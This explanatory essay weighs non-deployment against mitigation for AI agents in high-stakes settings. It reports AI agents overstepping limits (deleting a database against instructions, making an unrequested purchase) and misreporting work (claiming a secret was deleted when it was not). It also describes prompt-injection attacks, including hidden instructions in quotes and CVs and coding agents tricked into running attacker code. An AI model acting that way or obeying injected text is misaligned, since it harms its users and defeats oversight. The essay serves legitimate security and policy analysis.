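# Keeping agentic AI out of high-stakes settings: the "do not deploy" recommendation and the case for mitigation

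## What AI agents are and what makes a setting high-stakes

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through other software, without a person directing each step. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot running on the same model gives a person an answer to read, while an agent can also send emails, change database records or run code. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do routine office work. Some researchers and public bodies advise organisations to keep agents out of settings where a failure could cause serious harm, such as power grids, defence and the safety controls of industrial plants. They address this advice more to deployers, the organisations that use agents, than to the developers that build the models.

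There is no single agreed definition of an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead lists common features, which include some ability to plan, decide and act independently over several steps towards a goal set by a user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. NIST asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and the debate over high-stakes use is mostly about those agents too.

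### How an agent turns text into action

Suppose a power company sets up an agent in its purchasing office to get the parts for next month's substation maintenance. The scaffolding puts this goal into the model's prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of tools (search the inventory, read the shared mailbox, place an order). The model replies with text. If the text is a tool call, such as a search of the inventory for circuit-breaker seals, the scaffolding runs the search and adds the result to the prompt. The model then responds to the longer prompt, perhaps with a call to open a supplier's quote in the mailbox. The scaffolding adds the quote to the prompt, the model calls the order tool, and the scaffolding adds the order confirmation. The loop continues until the model writes a final report or some limit stops it.

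In this loop, the model only produces text. The scaffolding acts on that text, using the accounts and passwords that the company gave it. If the model misreads the quote and writes 400 seals where the crews need 40, the consequences depend on what the agent can do. If it can only read and draft, the result is a wrong line in a document, which a buyer will probably catch. If it can submit orders, the company has bought 400 seals. If other software automatically pays any invoice that matches an order, the company has also paid for them.

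IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space* from its *autonomy*. The action-space is what the agent's tools and permissions let it do, including whether it can write as well as read, and whether it can reach only a sealed test environment, the company's own systems or the outside world. Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps, from needing a person's approval for every action to having a person review the records afterwards. "Computer use" agents, which operate a screen and keyboard as a person would, have a very large action-space because nobody has to build a tool for each thing they do.

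Instructions alone do not reduce the range of actions an AI agent can take. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recounts two cases in which a system had the access it needed to act against its instructions. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database although its user had told it not to modify the code. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before irreversible actions such as purchases.

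An old rule in security engineering, *least privilege*, is to give a program or person only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The purchasing agent does not need the right to change suppliers' bank details, so it should not have it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with cyber security agencies from the other "Five Eyes" partners (the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand), describes a hypothetical company that ignores the rule. To save trouble, the company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and it checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access, including the ability to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took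 every action. Another invented scenario involves no break-in. Someone outside the IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

A *human approval* rule requires a person to agree before the agent carries out a given action. The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need approval. The rule is only as effective as the person's checking, and people who watch a mostly reliable machine tend to accept its output without checking it properly, which is known as *automation bias*.

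### Why language models mix up instructions and data

Someone outside the company wrote the supplier's quote in the example. Suppose the quote contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to update the payment record before ordering because the supplier has moved banks. A human buyer would never see the line, and if they did, they would wonder why a price list contained instructions. The model receives the company's instructions, the goal, the inventory results and the supplier's quote one after another in a single long text.

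If the model acts on the hidden line, the supplier (or whoever tampered with the quote) has carried out a *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This material is *untrusted data*, meaning anything an agent reads that someone other than its operator could have written or altered, such as web pages, incoming email and job applications. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview.

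Older software had similar holes, and engineers closed many of them by keeping commands and data apart. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares prompt injection to an attack on older telephone networks, which carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. A standard that spread in the 1980s stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Similarly, in an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries stop those commands from running because the database engine treats the form's contents only as data.

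David C argues that LLMs have no place for such a wall between instructions and data. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, mark which passages are data, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make an attack harder, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate instructions from data. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, though this is a cautious forecast about the present kind of model rather than a proof.

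He advises treating the model as a deputy that strangers can always confuse. In security, a "confused deputy" is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. The company should assume that the worst result of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is sound, but it removes much of the reason for having the agent. The purchasing agent, for example, could not place orders while reading a supplier's quote, because suppliers cannot place orders with themselves on the company's behalf.

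Agents can also fail without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a server's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they require restarts. Deployers can address both kinds of failure through *mitigation*, measures that make a failure less likely or less harmful while the agent stays in use. The risk that remains once all mitigations are in place is the *residual risk*. The alternative to mitigation is *non-deployment*, not using an agent for the task at all. David C writes mostly about mitigation but favours non-deployment for some systems, arguing that where security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good one for an LLM.

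### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when a plausible failure would cause severe harm, harm that is hard to reverse, or harm to people who did not choose the risk. The surplus seals in the purchasing office are only a nuisance, because they cost a limited sum, the supplier may take them back, and the company that chose to use the agent pays for them. An agent that opened the wrong breaker on the grid could endanger a crew working on a line and black out a town whose residents had no say in the decision to use it.

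Speed matters because it determines whether anyone can step in. Operational technology refers to the computer systems that control physical processes in places like power stations and waterworks. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies warn that when AI directly influences control in these systems, problems can escalate before operators notice them. For example, a person can close an opened breaker again in a minute, but the result is less reversible if other equipment has tripped in the first ten seconds.

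Technical checklists are most likely to leave out who bears the harm. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a risk threshold as the level of exposure that a society or an individual is willing to withstand, and hold that acceptable levels of harm from AI need democratic deliberation. A company that assesses the risk alone may well count only its own losses.

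Stix and colleagues note that a malfunction is not necessarily more likely in a high-stakes context, only more likely to have severe consequences. This matters for mitigation because a filter that catches half of all injection attempts makes failure less likely but does not limit what a successful attempt can do, whereas removing write access limits the damage.

The *Loss of Control Playbook* gives the most detailed account of high-stakes settings. Its subject is loss of control, which roughly means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues define a *deployment context* as an environment together with a use case. Scanning and transliterating archive documents for the military is therefore a different context from running its targeting system, and only the targeting system is high-stakes. They give two characteristics of a high-stakes context: one can reasonably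 expect a malfunction to have severe effects, and features such as complexity and little time to respond make it likely to cause cascading failures. Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They would reject deployment for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

I would not lean on that list too heavily as a general guide, is what a hospital manager might fairly reply.

 

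The *Playbook* leaves out harm below the level of a national emergency, so it probably excludes a wrong dose that kills one patient. The list is also based on little evidence. Stix and colleagues reviewed written scenarios of loss of control, none of which has happened, and found two concrete ones set in critical infrastructure and two in the military. They added AI research because of worries that AI could speed up its own development.

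The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also lists national security and critical infrastructure, but it adds cyber defence and leaves out AI research. Definitions of critical infrastructure vary too. As Stix and colleagues point out, an EU directive counts health, banking, public administration and space among its sectors of high criticality, while the US list omits some of the EU's sectors and includes dams and the defence industry.

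### One company, two different bans

A ban by sector and a ban by task give different answers inside the same power company:

| Task | Plausible failure | Ban on agents in critical infrastructure | Ban on agents in high-stakes tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising internal meetings | A wrong summary that colleagues can correct | No agent | Agent allowed |
| Ordering spare parts | Wasted money, a delayed repair | No agent | Agent allowed, with approval for large orders |
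| Changing firewall rules or access rights | An opening for an attacker | No agent | No agent |
| Switching breakers on the grid | Blackout, danger to crews | No agent | No agent |

The sector ban can also be too narrow. The fire-control system of an office block falls outside the EU sectors that Stix and colleagues list, though people could die if it failed.

Some companies already decide task by task how much to use an agent. IMDA describes Dayos, a business-software company that combines non-deployment and mitigation in one department. Dayos scored every type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the last 10 per cent, which includes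 changes to security and permissions.

Sorting actions by reversibility is harder than it looks from the percentages. Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible, and the reset itself is. But at a power company, an attacker who obtained a reset through the agent might use the account to do things that nobody can undo. A sector ban avoids such judgements, but it also forbids agents from summarising meetings.

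### Agents and older industrial automation

Power companies used automation long before LLMs, and the calls for non-deployment mostly don't cover it. Fixed automation follows rules that engineers wrote, such as the "ladder logic" that switches equipment when a reading crosses a limit. Predictive machine learning finds patterns in past data. For example, it might use a generator's sensor readings to estimate when it will need repair. CISA and its partners place both on a standard map of industrial systems that runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, close to the machinery, while LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

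A model that estimates the probability of failure from vibration readings can be wrong, and an attacker can feed it false readings. But the readings cannot instruct it to send an email or change a payment record, because it has no tools for those actions and does not take text instructions. The agencies urge caution about machine learning generally in active control, but their bluntest warning is narrower. They write that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

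The dispute is about agents that run on language models. The AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use them in sensitive contexts such as cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure, and the Five Eyes agencies advise using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Those who favour mitigation reply that organisations are deploying agents in sensitive contexts anyway, and that those that will not stop need to know how to limit the damage.

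## The case for not deploying agents in high-stakes settings

Two independent arguments support the advice to keep agents out of high-stakes settings. The security argument is that outsiders can take control of an agent through the material it reads, and that nobody can prevent this reliably enough for settings where a takeover could be disastrous. The judgement argument is that people should make certain decisions themselves, and that an agent makes too much of the decision for them even when it works as intended.

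### The security argument

The fullest recent version of the security argument is "Friendly Fire", the policy brief in the AI Now Institute's *Double Agents*, a release of 8 July 2026. It accompanies a technical write-up by two of the institute's researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, who got two popular coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex), running in modes where the agent approves most commands itself, to execute an attacker's code while checking someone else's software for security flaws. At its strongest, the argument is this:

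1. An agent that does useful work in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure has to read untrusted data.
2. The language model inside the agent cannot reliably tell instructions from data, and a better model of the same kind will not change that.
3. The agent also holds powers, such as running code or reaching critical systems, with which an attacker who controlled it could cause severe harm.
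4. No safeguard around the model makes a takeover unlikely enough, or harmless enough, for these settings while leaving the agent able to do the work.
5. Organisations should not use a system whose residual risk is higher than the setting can bear.
6. So organisations should not use agents in these settings.

The institute does not state premise 5, but few safety engineers would dispute it. Premise 1 is easiest to support in cyber defence, because a security tool has to read untrusted material to be of much use. Intelligence services are in a similar position, since their adversaries write much of what they read. The premise is weaker for critical infrastructure. If an agent sees only a plant's own temperature and pressure readings, an attacker might falsify those numbers but would have little room to insert an instruction.

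Premise 2 is David C's point that a model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of text. The AI Now Institute calls this an inherent limitation of the models' architecture and believes developers cannot fix it in the model itself.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4. Deployers already put filters, permission limits and human approval around models that they know attackers can mislead, so the argument fails if those measures work well enough. The institute is more cautious on this point than its headline advice suggests. It thinks deployers "will struggle to fully resolve" problems that come from the model's design. But governments license aircraft and chemical plants even though nobody fully resolves their risks either. A case for non-deployment has to show that the remaining risk is too high, not just that it is above zero.

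The best reason to think the risk is too high is that it comes from an opponent. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 injection attempts. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so the risk could be higher or lower. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it against every organisation with the same agent, while a defender who notices the early failures can shut the agent off. An engineer can use a pump's past breakdowns to estimate how often it will break down next year, but a filter's past success rate is a poor guide to the next attempt because attackers are studying how to get past it.

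Premise 4 is also easier to defend if the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to deploy the agent. In safety-critical industries, the operator normally has to show that a system is safe enough before using it, and critics do not have to show that it is dangerous. If that rule applies to agents, the institute needs only the weaker claim that nobody has yet shown the safeguards to be good enough. This also makes the conclusion weaker, because somebody might show next year that they are good enough.

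### Three recommendations with different reach

The institute makes three recommendations, and a deployer could follow one and reject the others without contradiction. One of the three is a ban on agents in the cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure sectors.

The institute separately recommends that, in every sector, an agent that reads untrusted data should not also be able to run arbitrary code or reach security-critical environments. The institute counts the agent's own host machine, its configuration files and remote services among these environments. The agent's output also should not inform decisions about security or safety, or go into an automated process that does not sanitize its input.

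The clause about informing decisions matters because it covers agents that can only write text. Suppose an agent summarises threat reports for a duty officer at the power company. An instruction hidden in one report could lead the agent to leave out another, and the officer wouldn't know it was missing.

The recommendation on combined powers is broad. Read strictly, it rules out the purchasing agent from the previous section, which reads suppliers' quotes and places orders through another system, even if the agent works for a bakery (though it is unclear whether an ordering system counts as "security-critical"). But the institute objects to these agents only as long as they have both the untrusted data and the powers, so a company can comply by removing either one. In practice this is a design rule, and someone who rejects premise 4 could still adopt it. The ban by sector needs premise 4,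 because it applies even to organisations that have separated the data from the powers.

The institute's remaining recommendation discourages deployment, even in more restricted forms, if the people who approve the agent's actions work fast or under time pressure. Its reasons are automation bias and "prompt fatigue", in which a person who has answered dozens of approval requests stops reading them. The attack on Claude Code and Codex is not evidence of these effects, since both agents ran in modes that seldom require human approval. The recommendation therefore depends on what experiments with human reviewers find.

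### "Not yet" and "never"

The institute takes two positions on how long its advice should last. It writes that the flaws call into question whether agents "can ever be fit for purpose" in safety-critical and national security uses. In the next sentence, it wants governments and other organisations to reconsider deployment "until these risks can be fully accounted for". A utility designing a control room to last twenty years would need to know whether the advice is temporary or permanent. If it is temporary, the utility might leave room for agents and review the question every year, but if it is permanent, the utility can save the money it would spend on making that room.

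By saying "not yet", the institute commits to withdrawing its advice if some condition is met. "Fully accounted for" is too vague to be that condition. It could mean that someone has measured the risks and limited the possible damage, which a deployer might achieve without fixing the model at all. It could also mean that someone has eliminated the risks, which nobody has done for any technology in use. Anyone who says "not yet" also has a reason to want research on safeguards to succeed.

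A test of four current models cannot establish that agents should never be deployed in high-stakes settings, because "never" covers every future design. The institute seems aware of this, because it writes that nobody can resolve the risks "with the current design of LLMs", which leaves other designs open. David C's forecast has the same limit. The evidence therefore supports at most "never with this kind of model", which is a form of "not yet", though the wait could be very long.

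It helps to sort failures by whether ordinary engineering is likely to fix them. *Agents of chaos*, a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and other universities, separates fundamental failures from contingent ones, according to Computer Weekly's *Is AI our agent, or are our governments becoming agents for AI?* In one of its cases, an agent reported that it had deleted a secret although the data remained recoverable. Better tools and checks might catch that, so deployers could reasonably wait for engineers to do more work. The study, like David C, attributes prompt injection to the structure of these systems. If that is right, deployers would have to wait for a different kind of model to fix it.

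Others who urge caution mostly say "not yet" rather than "never". The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", as quoted in ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. According to a summary on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, Khlaaf later told *WIRED*, in November 2026, that risk assessment is an existing field with rigorous standards and methods. Her appeal to standards also fits "not yet" better, because a system can in principle meet a standard.

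### Replies from developers and security researchers

Milanov and Khlaaf told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings and offered to help verify them. They also noted that such a report falls outside both companies' policies for disclosing security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Neither company had answered a request for comment when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* was published, and neither seems to have replied in public since. The existing replies come from people at smaller companies with a commercial interest in AI security.

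Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, supports the institute on premise 2. He told ITPro that this was one of four documented attacks in two months that used different techniques but all depended on untrusted text reaching an agent able to run commands. He also noted that the same attack had worked unchanged on four models from two companies. He concluded that the cause is structural and that no patch to the model will remove it.

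The evidence fits both his conclusion and another explanation. Milanov and Khlaaf tested different models in much the same setup, where each agent read untrusted files, could run commands, and decided for itself which commands were safe. When an attack works on four models in one setup, the cause could be something the models share or the setup itself.

Eljan Mahammadli, head of AI provenance at Polygraf AI, agrees that the underlying weakness is architectural and that developers cannot train it away. But he told Infosecurity Magazine that the damage comes from combining untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems in one process, guarded only by a safety classifier (a program that labels actions as safe or risky). He would separate these capabilities and add stronger controls while the agent runs. He therefore accepts premise 2 but rejects premise 4, and he sees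 no reason to give up on agents in defensive security.

He does not expect greater capability alone to help. In some runs, he noted, the more advanced models detected inconsistencies in the attack and carried it out anyway. The observation is useful because deployers often hope the next model will solve the problem.

Suppose a company uses separation so that one agent reads a stranger's software and can only fill in a form with three fields: whether it found a flaw, in which file, and on which line. A second program, which never sees the software, acts on the form. An instruction hidden in the software can no longer run commands on the company's machines, but it can still make the agent write "no flaw found", and the verdict is what the company bought the agent for. The institute's clause about outputs that inform security decisions covers this case, and Mahammadli's proposal does not fully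 answer it. A false verdict does little harm if the agent is one check among several, but it lets the attacker in if the company has dismissed its other reviewers because the agent is so good.

### Levels of autonomy and human control

A good enough defence could change everything in the security argument. The judgement argument starts from the control that people give up whenever they use an agent. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describe this loss of control as a matter of degree. They distinguish five levels, which the table applies to the power company's purchasing office.

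| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | In the purchasing office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does | The model summarises a quote for a buyer |
| Router | Which ready-made path to take | How each path works | The model sorts quotes into routine and urgent |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including which tool and inputs to use | What functions the program carries out | The model chooses the inventory search and enters "circuit-breaker seals" |
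| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | The model searches, reads quotes and orders until it ends the task |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running | The model writes and runs a program that nobody at the company planned for |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people rise with each step down this table, and that developers should not build the last kind of agent. They collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies, news articles and product marketing, identified fourteen values that agents affect, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and examined how greater autonomy affects each one. They find that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some values, including efficiency and assistance to users, but mainly adds risk for safety,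 security and privacy.

Their reasoning about security explains where they draw the line. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can open security holes that the developers never foresaw. Safety guardrails have the same weakness, because people set them in advance for the processes they can think of, and the agent can create others. Trust adds to the problem, because people are more likely to believe a system when it is wrong if it is usually right.

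Mitchell and colleagues analyze how harm could arise and did not measure how often it does. Their analysis makes it plausible that risk rises with autonomy, but it doesn't show how steeply, or whether the rise is steeper between the third and fourth levels than between the fourth and fifth. The strict line at the top level therefore rests mostly on their finding of "no clear benefit" from full autonomy, because even a modest extra risk is too much if there is nothing to gain.

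Their proposal is narrower than the AI Now Institute's in that it would not ban the purchasing agent, which is a multi-step agent and not a fully autonomous one. They think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit than fully autonomous ones. But the proposal is also wider, because it addresses developers and would rule out full autonomy in every setting, not only high-stakes ones.

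The threshold for full autonomy is also less clear than the table suggests. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent such as Claude Code writes and runs new code, which puts it at the top level of the table. But if it runs in a sealed test environment, it stays within constraints that somebody set, so it seems not to meet the written definition. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy differently, as the highest of three levels, where a system can develop its own objectives and works without responsible human oversight. A coding agent that pursues only the tasks its user sets is not fully autonomous in this sense.

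Mitchell and colleagues consider two views that oppose their own. The first, found in most marketing and much research, does not distinguish between degrees of agency. They answer that this causes confusion, and that naming the levels lets people see which one is the problem. The second view supports full autonomy. Its defenders hope fully autonomous agents would help people understand human intelligence or would compensate for human error and irrationality. Some also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds AGI, people should always keep some control over it.

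That reply does not adequately address human error. They themselves list as a benefit that hunger and lack of sleep do not affect how software treats people. Someone who thinks that human control makes outcomes worse will want a reason to keep it, and "humans should always maintain some level of control" repeats the claim in dispute.

Mitchell and colleagues' better answer is a case from 1980, when computers in the US warning system falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared the different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that human judgement is essential, particularly for high-stakes decisions, and that people need to be able to say "no". One case cannot establish that people correct machines more often than they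 make things worse, but it does show that to correct a machine, a person needs another source of information to check it against.

### Initiative and interpretation in the kill chain

The most developed form of the judgement argument is about war. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, examines agents in the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Her main case is data fusion, or combining reports from drones, radars, satellites, intercepted messages and people on the ground into one picture. Lattice, a product of the defence company Anduril, already does this with AI. She knows of no public evidence that a language model is at the centre of Lattice, and she says it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. Armed forces do intend to use them. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US defence department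 promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

In numbered steps, her argument is roughly as follows:

1. The use of lethal force is justified only if some person's judgement is a real part of the explanation for it.
2. The selection and interpretation of information about possible targets largely determine whom a military strikes.
3. When an agent running on a language model does this work, initiative and interpretation pass from people to the agent.
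4. Human involvement elsewhere, in testing, supervision or final approval, does not make up for the loss.
5. So militaries cannot justifiably use such agents for this work.

Premise 3 separates these agents from older military software, and Davidovic supports it with four features that make the agents attractive to commanders. The first is initiative. An older system asks a person for a decision at points that engineers fixed in advance, for instance whenever its confidence falls below a certain level. An agent can decide whether to ask, or to send another drone and carry on. If its records show that the shade of trees changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle before, it might go ahead at lower confidence. Engineers can write a rule about when it must ask, but the language model then interprets the rule.

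Agents interpret evidence as well as rules. Suppose a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted request for fuel implies a different number of trucks. Older software would average the reports or discard some of them. An agent might infer that the mismatch is significant, and nobody may be able to reconstruct how it reached that conclusion.

The third feature is pursuit of a goal. Given an order to maintain air superiority over a sector, an agent breaks it into smaller goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears, without waiting for instructions. In the process, it reinterprets the commander's intent. Finally, the agent keeps a memory that changes as it works, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. After a bad strike, investigators would have trouble telling whether the agent had relevant information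 that they lacked or had made a mistake.

Davidovic concludes that two kinds of authority move from people to the agent. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices that matter morally and legally. Epistemic authority, in her somewhat unusual sense, is the right and duty to form the beliefs those choices depend on. People in the chain may still press buttons, but their judgement has little effect on what happens.

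Almost everyone in the international debate accepts premise 1 in some form. The group of governmental experts negotiating on autonomous weapons under a UN convention calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in its draft text. But governments and scholars disagree about what this requires and why it matters. Some want human judgement because it makes weapons safer, and others because it lets courts and armies hold someone responsible, respects human dignity or keeps institutions stable. Davidovic therefore proposes a minimum that all of them could accept: a person's judgement should be among the first things mentioned when explaining why a military hit one target rather than another.

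Her conclusion applies only to agents that do data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, and only "under current and foreseeable conditions". She thinks human checks can still improve the safety of other military AI, such as systems that recognise objects for weapons.

### Three objections to the argument

Davidovic considers three objections, all to premise 4, the premise most open to challenge. According to each, human judgement enters elsewhere in the process.

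A critic might locate human control in development and testing, since several policy proposals already count control exercised before deployment. Davidovic agrees that people need not decide at every step. But she thinks that when people are too far removed from an outcome, their judgement no longer explains it, and that this happens when an agent rewrites its sub-goals and draws on its own memory. She admits that how far is too far is one of the most important questions in the debate, and she does not settle it.

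Supervision is the alternative she takes most seriously, because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who call for human judgement. She objects on practical grounds. An agent sifts so much data, in so many steps, that no person could follow it in real time, so any supervisor would need another AI system to monitor the agent. The human would then be judging whether the monitoring system works rather than whether the people in a truck are soldiers. She leaves open whether this might still be enough.

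The remaining objection is that a person makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him and left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the wrongful charge resulted from what the officer chose to pass on. Similarly, a commander who approves a target based on an agent's selection has contributed little of the judgement.

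The comparison works, but it invites the further objection that commanders have always depended on what others chose to show them. Davidovic can meet this objection when the others were human analysts, because a person selected the information and can answer for it. Older AI is harder for her to explain. A neural network that filters drone footage also selects what the commander sees, and no analyst can say exactly why. Davidovic would reply that engineers at least set the network's goals and thresholds beforehand. But if the network mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the engineers' choice of threshold explains very little about the strike. So either her argument also counts against some systems that armies already use, or those systems differ from agents only in degree. She could consistently accept the first option, but it would make her conclusion much less modest.

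The false alarm of 1980 supports her point about the final decision. Staff caught the error because they could compare several warning systems. If an agent had already merged the systems' outputs into a single picture and resolved the conflicts between them, a person would still have made the final decision, but without separate outputs to compare.

Davidovic thinks that militaries cannot justify these uses, but she does not campaign for a ban, which she considers unrealistic because armed forces and industry are already adopting agents. She proposes that governments stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it has no real effect, since a nominal human role is "window-dressing" that distracts from better measures. She also proposes that they develop new ways of testing these agents, including tests of people and machines working together, and require oversight mechanisms,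 including parts of the control software that no language model interprets. Finally, she proposes that they limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome, depending on what they want the judgement for.

### What a technical fix would change

The security argument would fail if researchers invented a model that reliably keeps instructions apart from data, because premise 2 would then be false. It would also fail if someone demonstrated safeguards strong enough to refute premise 4. In either case, a deployer who had avoided deploying agents only because of prompt injection would no longer have a reason to avoid it. Other risks would remain, such as agents that depart from their instructions without any attacker, which a UN scientific panel took up in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

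The same invention would not answer Davidovic's argument, because an agent that no outsider can hijack still decides which sensor to use, what a report means and when to consult a person. Greater accuracy would not answer it either, because people have more reason to hand over the selecting and interpreting to a more accurate agent. Engineers could return some of the initiative to people by hard-coding when the agent must stop and ask, as Davidovic suggests. But that makes the system less of an agent, and every stop reduces the speed that commanders want from it.

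Mitchell and colleagues are in between. Their reasons are mostly about risk, and they call for new methods to verify that agents stay within set limits and cannot override them. If the methods worked, agents that passed would not count as fully autonomous under the paper's definition. Their "never" can therefore still hold for fully autonomous agents as verification improves, but it rules out fewer agents.

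Whether the judgement argument supports "never" or only "not yet" depends on why human judgement matters. If it matters for safety, a long record of agents killing fewer civilians by mistake than human analysts do would be a strong reply, and the argument would become a "not yet" like the other. If it matters because someone must answer for a death, or because a person's life should not depend on a machine's reading of the evidence, no such record would count, and a defence ministry that held this view would not be waiting for better test results. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes the general point that people may think certain trade-offs between values should always remain with humans, even if AI agents become technically able to make them.

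## The official middle position: agents for low-risk tasks only

Government cyber security agencies accept most of the security argument but do not recommend a ban. They advise organisations to use agents for low-risk tasks and to keep people in control of anything riskier. The main texts are the Five Eyes guidance of May 2026, the principles for operational technology of December 2025, and two posts that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in May and August 2026. All of this is advice, and CISA and its partners state that following their principles is voluntary.

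### Low-risk tasks and high-stakes actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies open *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. On the same page, they write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Later they explain how to control riskier actions. Moderate-stakes actions require agreement among several agents, called multi-agent consensus, and high-stakes actions also require a person's approval. The agencies also want operators to keep "high-risk agents" in separate domains.

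If every organisation followed the first recommendation, there would seem to be no high-stakes actions left to approve. This may be an inconsistency left in a long document that six agencies drafted together. Or the later controls may be a *fallback recommendation*, meaning advice for those who do not follow the first.

The opening page supports the fallback reading. There the agencies say defenders need controls because agents have a growing role in critical infrastructure and defence, so they are evidently writing partly for readers who have already gone beyond low-risk tasks. But they never explicitly present the controls as a fallback. For example, they do not tell a power company to avoid high-stakes uses and then add that, if it won't, a person should at least approve each action.

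The two recommendations conflict much less if the first is about tasks and the later one is about actions. Installing patches on office computers might be a low-risk task, but the agent may try to restart a server while doing it. The agencies list system resets, connections out of the network and the deletion of critical records as actions that a person should review first. They also want mechanisms to stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier activity by itself. The intended reader also matters, because the consensus rule is in the advice for developers and vendors, who sell one product to many customers and cannot know what each customer will do with it.

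Some of the text still does not fit a limit of low-risk tasks only. An agent that performs only such tasks is hardly a "high-risk agent", unless the agencies mean one with a lot of access. Their conclusion advises organisations to *begin* with low-risk tasks, which suggests that riskier ones may follow, and elsewhere they describe a phased deployment in which access and autonomy grow as evaluations allow. The most plausible reading is that low-risk tasks are the limit for now, and that the stronger controls are for organisations that already exceed it or will have good reason to do so later. But readers have to work this out for themselves, and a company that wants an agent to switch breakers could cite the approval rule as permission.

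That company might also get less protection from multi-agent consensus than it expects. Suppose a hidden instruction fools each of three agents one time in ten. If their errors are independent, it fools all three once in a thousand attempts. If they run on the same model and read the same document, a wording that fools one will often fool the others, and all three could be fooled close to one time in ten. The agencies also warn that a single compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

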